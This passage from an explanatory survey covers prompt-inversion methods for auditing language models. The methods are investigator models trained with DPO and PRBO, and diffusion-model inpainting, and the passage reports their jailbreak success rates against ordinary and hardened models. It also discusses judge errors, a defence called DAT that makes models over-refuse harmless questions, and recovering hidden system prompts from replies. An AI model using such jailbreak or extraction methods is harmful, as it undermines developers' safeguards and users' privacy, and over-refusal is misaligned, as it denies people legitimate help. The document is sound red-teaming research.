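where q_prev is the average of the earlier investigators. As an invented example, let the output be "The soup of the day is leek and potato." A prompt asking the model to repeat the sentence has a log p(y|x) of −0.1, and "What soup do you have today?" has −3, so stage 3 prefers copying. Suppose the first investigator then writes the copying prompt 30% of the time (a log-probability of −1.2) and the question about six times in a million (−12). With λ at 0.5, the copying prompt now scores −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 and the question scores −3 + 6 = 3. The second investigator will learn to ask the question.

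Li and colleagues show that these rounds are a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956 that solves a series of simpler problems and averages the solutions. The final product is a mixture that picks one of the trained investigators at random to write each prompt.

The penalty works poorly if the earlier investigator has collapsed too far. Such an investigator gives a high probability to only a few exact wordings, so the next one can presumably avoid the penalty by changing a word or two. In the jailbreak experiments, each round of stage 4 ran DPO 15 times, and Li and colleagues based the penalty on the investigator from the second run, which used similar tricks but still varied its wording. After too many DPO runs, the prompts could also turn into gibberish, and the scores fell sharply.

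### A test with known answers

The first experiment used the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which has no refusal training. Li and colleagues took 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and had the model continue each one. The continuations became the target outputs, so every output had at least one prompt known to produce it. They fine-tuned the investigator on a million pairs of passages and continuations, reinforced it on 25,000 further outputs and tested it on 4,096.

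The scores below are log p(y|x), presumably averaged over the output's tokens, so values closer to zero are better. "Best" is the highest score among several prompts for each output.

| Investigator | Average | Best | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO, no penalty) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
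| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO raised the typical probability of each token from 29% to 40% but cut diversity by more than half. The combined investigator's average is the mean of the four rounds, so it is worse than that of DPO alone. The combined investigator does better than DPO when the auditor can try several prompts and keep the best, as most auditors would, because different strategies work for different outputs.

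One target output was a passage about the red panda. After supervised training alone, the investigator wrote a general introduction to the animal. After DPO, it put most of the target passage in its prompt so that the model might repeat it. The second round produced a prompt resembling a fact sheet, with sizes and weights, and the third produced the opening of a news story about red panda research. These are different ways of leading a model to the same text, so the penalty worked as intended in this example.

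The stated goal was to find prompts at least as effective as the original passages. The results do not include scores for the original passages, so readers cannot tell how close the investigators came.

### Jailbreaks on AdvBench

Li and colleagues then tested attacks on the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B using AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. AdvBench contains harmful strings, such as threats, and harmful requests. An attack on a string succeeds if the model's most likely reply is exactly that string. For requests, the target output is an agreeable opening line, as in GCG, and a GPT-4 judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The DPO reward for requests also included a harmfulness score from a Llama judge, since a model can write the opening line without producing anything dangerous after it.

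For each item the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the one that made the target output most probable became the attack.

| Investigator | 574 harmful strings | 50 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.6% | 42% |
| Round 1 (DPO, no penalty) | 98.8% | 98% |
| Round 2 | 95.3% | 88% |
| Round 3 | 97.6% | 80% |
| Round 4 | 98.1% | 86% |
| All four rounds combined | 97.7% | 98% |

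The paper's headline figure of 100% on the harmful requests comes from an investigator trained with DPO alone. That figure is higher than the 98% above by one request out of 50.

The 98.8% result on harmful strings is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompts in the printed examples from all four rounds contain the whole target sentence and an instruction to repeat it. Measured diversity rose from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth, but most of the change was in the phrasing, which also became more garbled. The penalty depends on the probability of a prompt's exact wording, so the investigator can reduce it by rewording the instruction to repeat. It found other strategies for the red panda passage, perhaps because a base model will continue the text from many kinds of lead-in. A chat model, by contrast, is unlikely to produce a threat word for word unless the prompt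 supplies the wording.

Few auditors would consider a model repeating a threat on request a serious failure. Copying is also easy to learn. An investigator with only a billion parameters succeeded on 100% of the strings and 84% of the harmful requests.

The harmful requests are a better test, though two of the five prompts printed for them ask for only a single line or sentence, which leaves little room for anything dangerous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 judge produces some false positives.

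The training data also overlaps with the test data. To get 5,000 outputs for DPO, Li and colleagues prompted Llama with three items at a time from the AdvBench test sets to generate similar ones. The investigator was therefore trained on close relatives of the test items, and perhaps on near-copies of some. The overlap doesn't put GCG at an unfair disadvantage, because GCG optimises against each test item directly. But the argument for amortised search is that an investigator can handle outputs it wasn't trained on, and this experiment provides little evidence about that.

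#### The comparison with forward search

Li and colleagues compare their results with GCG's 57% on strings and 56% on requests. Those figures come from Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, an older model, with a different selection of test items. Li and colleagues note that the figures are not directly comparable, but still conclude that the investigators significantly outperform GCG. That is probably true, since GCG has looked weak elsewhere, but nobody ran both methods on the same model.

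In the same comparison, "adaptive attacks", a forward search published in 2024, has a quoted score of 100% on the harmful requests. The investigator matched this score, the best of any forward method on the benchmark, with shorter prompts of at most 128 tokens. Because both methods reached the maximum score, 50 requests to one small open model can't show which is more effective.

### Where the attacks came from

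Li and colleagues also tested the prompts on models the investigator had not been trained for. In the main experiment, the first two stages used prompts from WildChat, a record of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the experiment with prompts from UltraChat, whose conversations are entirely synthetic.

| Model attacked | Harmful strings (WildChat) | Harmful requests (WildChat) | Harmful requests (UltraChat) |
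|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (the training target) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Against the Llama models the choice of prompts made little difference. Against the closed models it made a large one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 13 successes in 50 to none, and GPT-4o with the attack in the system prompt went from 14 to none. (The remaining GPT-4o row fell from 8 to 4, which could be chance.)

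Li and colleagues ran this comparison because they suspected that WildChat contains jailbreaks written by people. One prompt in their paper, which the investigator generated after supervised training alone, supports this suspicion. It includes a greeting that names ChatGPT and a request to play a criminal with no restrictions, although the target model was Llama.

The most likely explanation is that the investigator learned what works on Llama through reinforcement learning, while most of what worked on the closed models came from people who had already attacked ChatGPT. If so, the investigator is good at adapting known tricks to new requests. This makes it useful for checking a model for old weaknesses, but less useful for finding new kinds of attack.

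The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two collections differ in other ways. WildChat supplied about 110,000 prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters, and UltraChat supplied more than a million, all under 100 tokens. Longer prompts may transfer better regardless of who wrote them. A cleaner test would remove the jailbreaks from WildChat and change nothing else. It is also unclear whether the closed models received all 25 prompts for each request or only the one that scored best on Llama. Both closed models are now more than two years old.

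### Starting from a written description

A fixed target string covers only one wording of a failure, which was also a weakness of Pfau and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues therefore let the auditor describe the behaviour with a question about the reply and the answer the auditor is looking for. A café owner might ask "Does the reply promise a refund?" and look for "Yes". A second language model, the verifier, reads the target model's reply and gives the probability of that answer.

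The researchers first tried rewarding prompts directly for the verifier's score. In an early test, this did no better than supervised training alone. Both scored −1.13, where higher is better. So they split the task in two. One investigator reads the description and writes a response that would satisfy it, such as "I'm sorry about the cold soup. We'll refund you in full." Another reads that response and writes a prompt to elicit it, using the same method as before. This scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts from which the researchers had derived the descriptions.

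The intermediate response probably helps because it lets training distinguish between prompts that all fail. If no prompt gets the café's assistant to promise a refund, every prompt receives about the same low score from the verifier. But the probability that the assistant writes one particular refund message still differs from prompt to prompt, even when it is very low.

#### False statements

Li and colleagues first applied the investigator to false statements. They took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, and looked for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B support them. With 25 prompts per answer, the investigator succeeded for 81.7% of the answers after supervised training alone, 83.7% after DPO and 85.2% with three rounds combined. Pooling the prompts from all three rounds raised this to 93%, but with 75 prompts per answer instead of 25.

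Reinforcement therefore added only 3.5 percentage points. We also don't know how much the inverse model contributed, because the experiment has no baseline of simply asking Llama each TruthfulQA question 25 times. As the first section showed, repetition alone can produce high success rates.

The two printed examples differ greatly in value. In one, the investigator asks about the sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama replies that the cape's colour helps stimulate the animal's instinct to charge. This is a real misconception, given in answer to a question a curious person might ask. In the other, the target is the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator writes a passage narrated by someone just bitten, and Llama continues the story. The verifier may have been right that the reply supports the claim, but Llama was writing fiction. The 85%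 includes both kinds of response, in unknown proportions.

#### Aberrant behaviours

For the second application, Li and colleagues wanted to search systematically for disturbing personalities like Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that expressed attachment to a journalist. They had GPT-4o extract 3,804 descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. One describes a person who has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions. The success rate was 75.5% after supervised training and about 81% after every later stage.

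The investigator got a reply that suggested hoarding by asking the model to rewrite a passage from the point of view of someone who can't throw things away. Any competent chatbot would comply, and its developers would want it to. Sydney was alarming because a user could trigger its behavior without asking for a character of that kind. A description of the reply alone can't capture this difference, so the auditor also has to restrict the prompts.

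### Rare behaviours and later investigators

Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) addresses this problem. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, its investigator models write realistic prompts for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Realistic prompts make the search harder because a well-trained model almost never misbehaves in response to one. If every attempt gets a reward of zero, the investigator can't learn which attempts came closest.

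Transluce proposed the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how readily a prompt produces a given behaviour. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that the investigator's prompt goes to a modified version of the target model that shows the behaviour readily. The reward then depends on how likely the original model would have been to write the same responses.

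The reasoning is easiest to follow for a behaviour that is either present or absent. Let r(y|x) be the modified model's probability of response y, and suppose that all its responses show the behaviour. Then

log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [ log p(y|x) − log r(y|x) ]

where the average runs over the modified model's responses. If it comes to −9.2, the original model shows the behaviour at least once in 10,000 replies. For a second prompt with an average of −6.9, it does so at least once in 1,000. An auditor who sampled 100 replies to each prompt could easily see no failures at all, but the bound gives the second prompt the higher reward.

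In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*, published in September 2025, Transluce trained a single investigator on many related harmful requests at once. Burzyński and colleagues reused those requests to compare three ways of training an investigator: PRBO, training directly against the target model, and their own curriculum method. The curriculum starts with a version of the target that they have trained not to refuse, then restores its refusals step by step as the investigator improves.

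They trained each investigator on 8 requests and tested it on 39 others, with a strict judge and success rates for a single try:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

This is much better evidence for amortised search than AdvBench provided. The test requests weren't in the training set, the target models are newer, and an investigator with 9 billion parameters succeeded more than half the time against much larger targets. But the 39 requests belong to the same family as the 8, so the result doesn't show that an investigator can generalise to a different kind of failure.

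PRBO did far worse when Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each of a few especially difficult requests. It almost never succeeded, while the curriculum had the higher average in all twelve combinations of request and target, with success rates from under 1% to 61%. Many of the PRBO investigators were still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training. A reverse model trained on plain text wouldn't have this problem, but an investigator built from a chat model inherits that model's refusals. Training on several requests together may help because the easier ones let the investigator learn something before it faces the hard ones. (Burzyński and colleagues built their own version of PRBO with a different modified target, so its failures may not all be Transluce's.)

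These newer investigators write a prompt directly from a description of the behaviour, without an intermediate response. They are no longer strictly inverse models, although PRBO still uses sample responses to calculate the reward. The name "investigator agent" is now also used for general-purpose models with instructions and auditing tools, in work such as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A later section covers these agents. Li and colleagues had suggested letting investigators hold whole conversations, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) examines that approach.

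Transluce continued its work on exact outputs with *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* in August 2026, but its largest published collection of failures came from forward search. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) looked for strange or harmful replies to single user messages in six recent open models. One of their methods gradually evolved prompts towards a behaviour with access to the model's internals, and the other generated many prompts and tested them all. They found more than 1,300 patterns. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replies in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of replies to a given prompt, and others in nearly all.

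Chowdhury and colleagues put much of their work into the judge. An early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, and automated search tends to find and exploit such flaws. The researchers had people label the transcripts the search found, used a language model to revise the rubric wherever its results differed from those labels, and repeated this until the two consistently matched, a process that might have excluded Li and colleagues' vampire story.

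## Diffusion language models that fill in a missing prompt

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so an auditor can supply a target output, leave blanks where the prompt would go, and let the model complete them. The model doesn't need to be fine-tuned to write prompts, as Li and colleagues' model did, or trained on reversed text, as LEDOM did.

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues turned this idea into an attack in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), which they revised in 2026 with new tests. They call the method inpainting, a term from image editing for filling in a missing part of a picture.

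### Blanks in any order

A masked diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens in a passage from the remaining tokens on either side. Unlike a forward model, it therefore learns to predict earlier tokens from later ones when the hidden tokens fall near the start of the passage.

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) describes how a diffusion language model generates text. The model starts with only blanks. At each step, it predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and turns the rest back into blanks.

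Inpainting changes only the starting point. In this invented example, the prompt has room for six tokens and the target output is "We open at nine on Sundays."

| Tokens filled | Prompt | Target output (fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | We open at nine on Sundays. |
| 2 | When □ □ □ □ ? | We open at nine on Sundays. |
| 4 | When □ □ open Sundays ? | We open at nine on Sundays. |
| 6 | When do you open Sundays ? | We open at nine on Sundays. |

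A reverse language model would have to write the same question from right to left, whereas the diffusion model can fill in the easy tokens first and use them to choose the harder ones.

Lüdke and colleagues used LLaDA-MoE, an open diffusion model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, without any instruction tuning. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Put 64 blanks in front of the target output.
2. Hide a random part of the target output, because the model trained on texts with gaps throughout.
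3. Predict the blanks in the prompt and keep the most confident prediction.
4. Restore the target output in full and go back to step 2, until the prompt has no blanks left.

The algorithm also bars the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, because the diffusion model would otherwise insert its own markers, which have no special function in other models. In the main experiments the model always took its top prediction, so the variety among prompts for the same output presumably comes from the random hiding in step 2.

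The method does not run the target model until the prompts are finished. Lüdke and colleagues also tried using the target model to guide generation. At each step, they drafted eight versions of the prompt and kept the one that gave the target output the highest probability under the target model. Once they counted the extra runs of the target model, guidance worked no better than generating more prompts without it. Unguided prompts also have the advantage that an auditor can reuse them on any number of target models.

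### The chance that one of many prompts works

Let a be the chance that one sampled prompt works on the target model. By the formula for repeated attempts from the first section, the chance that at least one of N independent prompts works is

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

If one prompt in a thousand works, 100 samples succeed about 10% of the time and 2,000 samples about 86% of the time.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using the average a for a whole benchmark can be badly misleading. Suppose a is 0.01 for half the requests and 0.0001 for the other half. With 2,000 samples per request, the average of about 0.005 would predict success on practically every request. The actual success rate would be 59%, because attempts would succeed on only 18% of the harder half.

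Lüdke and colleagues wanted to say something about a before running the attack, so they related it to ordinary text. Some share of the prompts that come before the target output in ordinary text would lead to a harmful reply. If the diffusion model and the target model both behave like ordinary text, a should be close to that share. The argument needs two assumptions, stated in terms of total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

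- Surrogate fidelity: given the target output, the diffusion model's distribution over prompts is within ε₁ of the distribution in ordinary text.
- Target fidelity: for every prompt, the target model's distribution over responses is within ε₂ of the distribution in ordinary text.

From these they prove that

P(at least one prompt works) ≥ 1 − (1 − (s − ε₁))ᴺ

Among prompts that precede the target output in ordinary text, s is the share whose expected score in ordinary text is at least τ + ε₂. Scores run from 0 to 1, and τ is the score that counts as a success.

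These assumptions are very demanding, though the first version of the paper calls them mild. If s is 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing unless ε₁ is below 0.001. A diffusion model would have to match the true distribution over 64-token prompts to within a tenth of a percentage point, which seems out of reach for any current model.

Target fidelity is less likely to hold, because safety training is meant to make the target model's answers differ from those in ordinary text. Suppose a harmful answer follows a certain prompt 90% of the time in ordinary text, but the target model gives one only 1% of the time. Then ε₂ is at least 0.89. With τ at 0.5, a prompt would need an expected score of 1.39 to count towards s, but the maximum score is 1. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a model that refuses well.

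Lüdke and colleagues accept that safety training deliberately moves models away from ordinary text. They reply that the attack only needs some working prompts to remain in the region where the diffusion model samples, and that its measured success rates show they do. This is a fair defence of the attack, but it gives up most of the theory. If a is simply the measured success rate of the samples, the formula holds for prompts from any source, including randomly generated ones, so experiments have to establish whether inpainted prompts get past safety training.

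### Ordinary and hardened models

Lüdke and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For each request, the target output was the opening line of a compliant reply, supplied by the benchmark and similar to the targets GCG uses. They sampled 2,000 prompts per request and tried them on three ordinary chat models and three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. The hardened versions were LAT, which is trained against disturbances to the model's internal activity; Circuit Breakers, which disrupts that activity when it heads towards harmful content; and MixAT, which is trained against a mixture of attacks.

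The table gives attack success rates when each method's prompts come from elsewhere. GCG, for instance, optimised its prompts on the ordinary Llama 3.

| Attack | Phi 4 Mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29% | 72% | 70% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41% | 66% | 25% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
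| Inpainting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Even when the other methods could optimise against each hardened model directly, none exceeded 77%. The inpainted prompts were also about as fluent as ordinary user messages, so a perplexity filter would let them through.

The results on hardened models are unexpected, because a model trained on ordinary text has no information about the target's refusals. Another experiment in the paper may partly explain them. Lüdke and colleagues had an uncensored Llama model paraphrase each request 2,000 times. The paraphrases succeeded on 59% of requests against LAT, 41% against Circuit Breakers and 20% against MixAT, far more than GCG or PAIR did. Evidently, hardening had made the models resistant to optimised strings but left them vulnerable to some plain rewordings.

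Inpainting did much better than paraphrasing with the same number of prompts, so variety alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that a paraphraser has to keep the form of a request, while inpainting can produce any text that might come before the opening line. The printed examples look like fragments of web pages, such as a news item followed by a question about it. Refusal training may include few such prompts.

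#### Unequal budgets

Inpainting, best-of-N and the paraphrasers had 2,000 tries per request, so the comparison with best-of-N is fair. PAIR was at an unfair disadvantage because it had only 20. GCG ran for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, so it used a great deal of computation but tested far fewer finished prompts.

Lüdke and colleagues also report that inpainting takes orders of magnitude less computation than competing methods, but they count only the computation that produces the prompts, not the target model's replies. This favours inpainting, which sends 2,000 prompts per request. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, later timed the process with LLaDA, an older diffusion model. Writing a 64-token prompt took about 0.8 seconds on one GPU, and getting and judging the reply took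 slightly longer.

In the test on OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, at its minimal thinking setting, each method had 100 prompts per request. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, best-of-N on 13%, GCG on 4% and PGD, another gradient method, on 1%. The two gradient methods had to transfer prompts from Llama 3, which rarely works, so best-of-N is the meaningful comparison. This version of ChatGPT-5 dates from August 2025, and these results are weak evidence of how newer models would fare.

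### What the judge counted

A request counted as broken if StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, scored any of its 2,000 replies above 0.5. If a judge wrongly scored one harmless reply in a thousand above that threshold, 86% of requests would count as broken even if the attack never produced a harmful reply.

The score also depends on whether the judge is given the original request or the inpainted prompt. An inpainted prompt can be milder than the original request, and the reply to it may be harmless as an answer to the original. Lüdke and colleagues write the score as a function of the reply and the prompt that produced it, but don't specify which request they gave the judge. Limbach and colleagues used the original request. The two teams share members and used the same attack software, so Lüdke and colleagues probably did the same in their earlier tests.

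Limbach and colleagues gave every method 512 tries on 40 JailbreakBench requests. Each cell below shows two success rates, the first counting any score above 0.5 as a success and the second counting only scores above 0.8.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Circuit Breakers | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (512 prompts, no refinement) | 90% → 40% | 47% → 12% | 68% → 12% |
| Best-of-N | 100% → 72% | 55% → 12% | 0% → 0% |
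| Inpainting | 95% → 50% | 85% → 25% | 78% → 23% |

With a fair budget, PAIR comes close to inpainting against LAT at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, inpainting still leads on both hardened models, but its success rates fall by more than two-thirds. On the ordinary Llama 3, best-of-N does better than inpainting.

There are good reasons to prefer the higher threshold. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. The labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The labellers were not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. That study didn't include inpainting among its five attacks, but Limbach and colleagues ran a similar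 check that did. By StrongREJECT's scores, at the 0.8 threshold, inpainting succeeded on 36.7% of requests against Circuit Breakers. When one of the researchers read every reply counted in that figure, without knowing which attack had produced it, the rate fell to 11.7%.

So the 98% and 100% scores against hardened models probably far overstate real harm. The ranking of the methods seems more reliable, because Best-of-N had as many chances to benefit from judging errors and still scored 6% against LAT and 2% against MixAT. However, replies to inpainted prompts stay closer to the topic, so the judge may wrongly count them as harmful more often.

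Limbach and colleagues also found a bug in the original attack code, which the original team has since fixed. The revised paper reports slightly higher success rates than the first version for the same diffusion model, 96% instead of 91% on LAT and 98% instead of 93% on Circuit Breakers, so the bug doesn't seem to have caused the result. To its credit, the group, based mostly at the Technical University of Munich, produced the strongest evidence against its own headline numbers in later work.

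### What left-to-right training does to inversion

Inpainting works only with diffusion models that haven't been instruction-tuned. Lüdke and colleagues found that instruction-tuned diffusion models were poor at generating attack prompts, though they give no success rates. Instruction tuning trains the model to fill in a response to a given prompt, and the model apparently loses its ability to fill in a prompt from a response, even though its architecture still allows it to fill in blanks anywhere.

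This fits what Coda-Forno and colleagues found with the reversal curse, where models could recall an entity in reverse only if training had sometimes hidden it. Instruction tuning a diffusion model hides responses and leaves prompts visible, so the model is no longer trained to infer prompts from responses, which is what an auditor needs. A model's ability to infer backwards seems to depend less on its architecture than on which parts of the text it was trained to predict.

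A comparison of three diffusion models points the same way. The table gives attack success rates on the hardened models.

| Diffusion model | Tokens of diffusion training | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Dream's developers built it by converting Qwen2.5, a forward model, to diffusion. Lüdke and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to this history and partly to less training. They take the overall trend as evidence that more training makes a better attacker.

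The numbers fit the first explanation better. LLaDA-MoE was trained on almost nine times as much text as LLaDA, but its success against LAT was only 2 points higher. LLaDA was trained on four times as much text as Dream, and its success was 93 points higher. Dream's 0.58 trillion tokens also exclude the text that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on. But the three models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A proper test would be to train two diffusion models on the same text, with only one starting from a forward model's weights.

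Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could release only the instruction-tuned versions of their diffusion models, so that attackers can't use them to fill in prompts. This would give modest protection at best, because the base versions of LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE are already public, and anyone with the weights of an instruction-tuned model could probably train it to fill in prompts again. Even a forward model can learn to write prompts from responses, as Li and colleagues' investigators did.

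### Tuning the generator

Plain inpainting doesn't use failed prompts to improve later ones, so Limbach and colleagues added a training loop called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). LLaDA writes prompts for 60 harmful requests, the target model answers them, and StrongREJECT scores the answers. The researchers then pair high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones for the same request and train LLaDA on the pairs with DPO, the method Li and colleagues used. They repeat this for six rounds, with 15,360 prompts in each.

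IHO's design is close to an investigator's, but its reward comes from the target model's actual reply, so it needs no probabilities from that model and can attack a commercial service. It also doesn't favour prompts that only elicit an agreeable opening line.

On the 40 requests in the earlier table, which IHO hadn't trained on, tuning raised success at the 0.8 threshold from 25% to 72% against Circuit Breakers, from 23% to 45% against LAT, and from 50% to 80% against the ordinary Llama 3. The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed filter, using 128 tries per request. Plain inpainting succeeded on 27.5% of requests and IHO on 85%. A generator tuned on the open model Qwen 2.5 32B did even better, at 92.5%, perhaps because a weaker target gave it more successes to learn from. (Limbach and colleagues had considered attacking OpenAI's models,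 but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary tests, although they had a research grant for such work.)

Some of IHO's improvement is real, but the StrongREJECT figures exaggerate it. Because StrongREJECT supplied the reward, the generator may have learned to score well on that judge in particular. With HarmBench's judge, the gain against Circuit Breakers shrank from 47 points to 10, and the gain against the ordinary Llama 3 disappeared. More of the gain against LAT remained, at 20 points. After the researchers used human labels to correct the rates, IHO still beat inpainting, but the rates were lower, especially on Circuit Breakers.

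Few other groups have tested inpainting. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found only four published papers that use diffusion models to attack text models. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, object that inpainting gives the attacker little control over the prompt and often fails on complex targets, which forces many repetitions. They instead use a forward search that follows the same pattern as GCG, but a diffusion model suggests the replacement tokens, so the candidates stay readable. The search needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

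Turbal and colleagues also argue that guided inpainting can't work properly, because an ordinary target model can't process a prompt that still contains blanks. The revised algorithm avoids this problem by filling in the whole prompt before scoring it, and Turbal and colleagues' own method does much the same.

Dumitrescu and colleagues use far fewer prompts. They steer the diffusion model away from prompts that activate the neurons associated with refusal, and this steering doesn't use the target model. With 20 prompts per request, they report success rates of 77.1% on Llama 3 8B and 74.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their result suggests that guidance can help after all if it uses a better signal than the probability of an opening line, although nobody has compared the two kinds of guidance under the same conditions.

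### Training a model to resist the prompts

A developer can use the same prompts for defence. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing adversarial training prepares a model for worst-case disturbances around a small, fixed set of prompts, so it can miss simple variations such as the same request in the past tense. Inpainting can sample many more of the prompts that naturally lead to harmful responses.

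Distributional adversarial training (DAT) starts with 1,000 inpainted prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. It tries all the prompts on the model to be protected and keeps the 16 per request that draw the most harmful replies. It then trains the model to refuse these prompts, even after an optimiser has shifted each prompt's internal vectors in the direction that makes the harmful response most likely. A penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes on ordinary conversations.

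To test the effect of each component separately, they also trained one Llama 3 8B model with only the shifted vectors and another with only the inpainted prompts. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench at the 0.5 threshold. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one method succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
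|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Shifted vectors only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The two ingredients protect against different attacks. Training on readable prompts makes a model more resistant to them but leaves it vulnerable to scrambled spelling, and shifting the vectors has nearly the opposite effect. On Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT lowered inpainting's success rate from 99% to 14%, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 18%.

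The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per request, the model resisted inpainting on 39% of requests, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46%. When prompt inversion is used for defence, it is therefore worth testing the drafts on the target model.

DAT also made the models refuse more harmless questions. The last column shows how often they answered XSTest questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. After DAT, Llama 3 answered fewer than half of them, and Qwen's rate fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. Hu and colleagues describe this as competitive with other adversarial training, which is true for Llama, where the shifted vectors alone lowered the rate just as much. A company would still hesitate to release a chatbot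 that refuses so many legitimate questions. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen.

The defence has also been tested only against the plain version of the attack it was trained on. The harmful requests in the test came from a different benchmark, but the same diffusion model wrote the prompts for both training and testing, and it wasn't adapted to the defended model. Limbach and colleagues didn't attack a DAT model, but they did attack a Llama 2 model whose training used shifted vectors alone. Tuning the generator raised success against that model from 75% to 100% by the same 0.5 threshold, so an attacker who adapts would probably do better against DAT than the table suggests.

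## Recovering hidden instructions from a model's replies

To learn what a company told its chatbot to do, an auditor has to recover particular text already in the model's context, whereas an auditor testing for failures can use any prompt that produces one. Most of that text is in the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and vendor-published system prompts, describes them as product teams' main control over an application and notes that companies rarely publish them.

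The same methods can expose what private users type, such as a patient's question about a symptom. Some services split a large model between computers with different owners, where each computer runs a few layers and passes its results to the next. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, point out that the owner of the last computer sees the reply and could try to infer the prompt from it.

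### Evidence from many replies

A single short reply can fit thousands of prompts, but an auditor can usually put many questions to a deployed product, and the hidden instruction stays the same. If x is the instruction, u₁ to uₙ are the auditor's questions and y₁ to yₙ are the replies, each from a separate conversation, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | all replies) ∝ p(x) · p(y₁ | x, u₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, uₙ)

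Suppose an auditor thinks a café told its assistant either to be friendly or to promote the soup, and considers the friendly instruction 100 times more likely. She asks what goes well with coffee, and the assistant suggests soup. If the assistant would suggest soup 60% of the time under the soup instruction and 5% of the time under the friendly one, this reply multiplies the odds in favor of the soup instruction by 12. Three such replies multiply the odds by 1,728, making the soup instruction about 17 times more likely than the friendly one.

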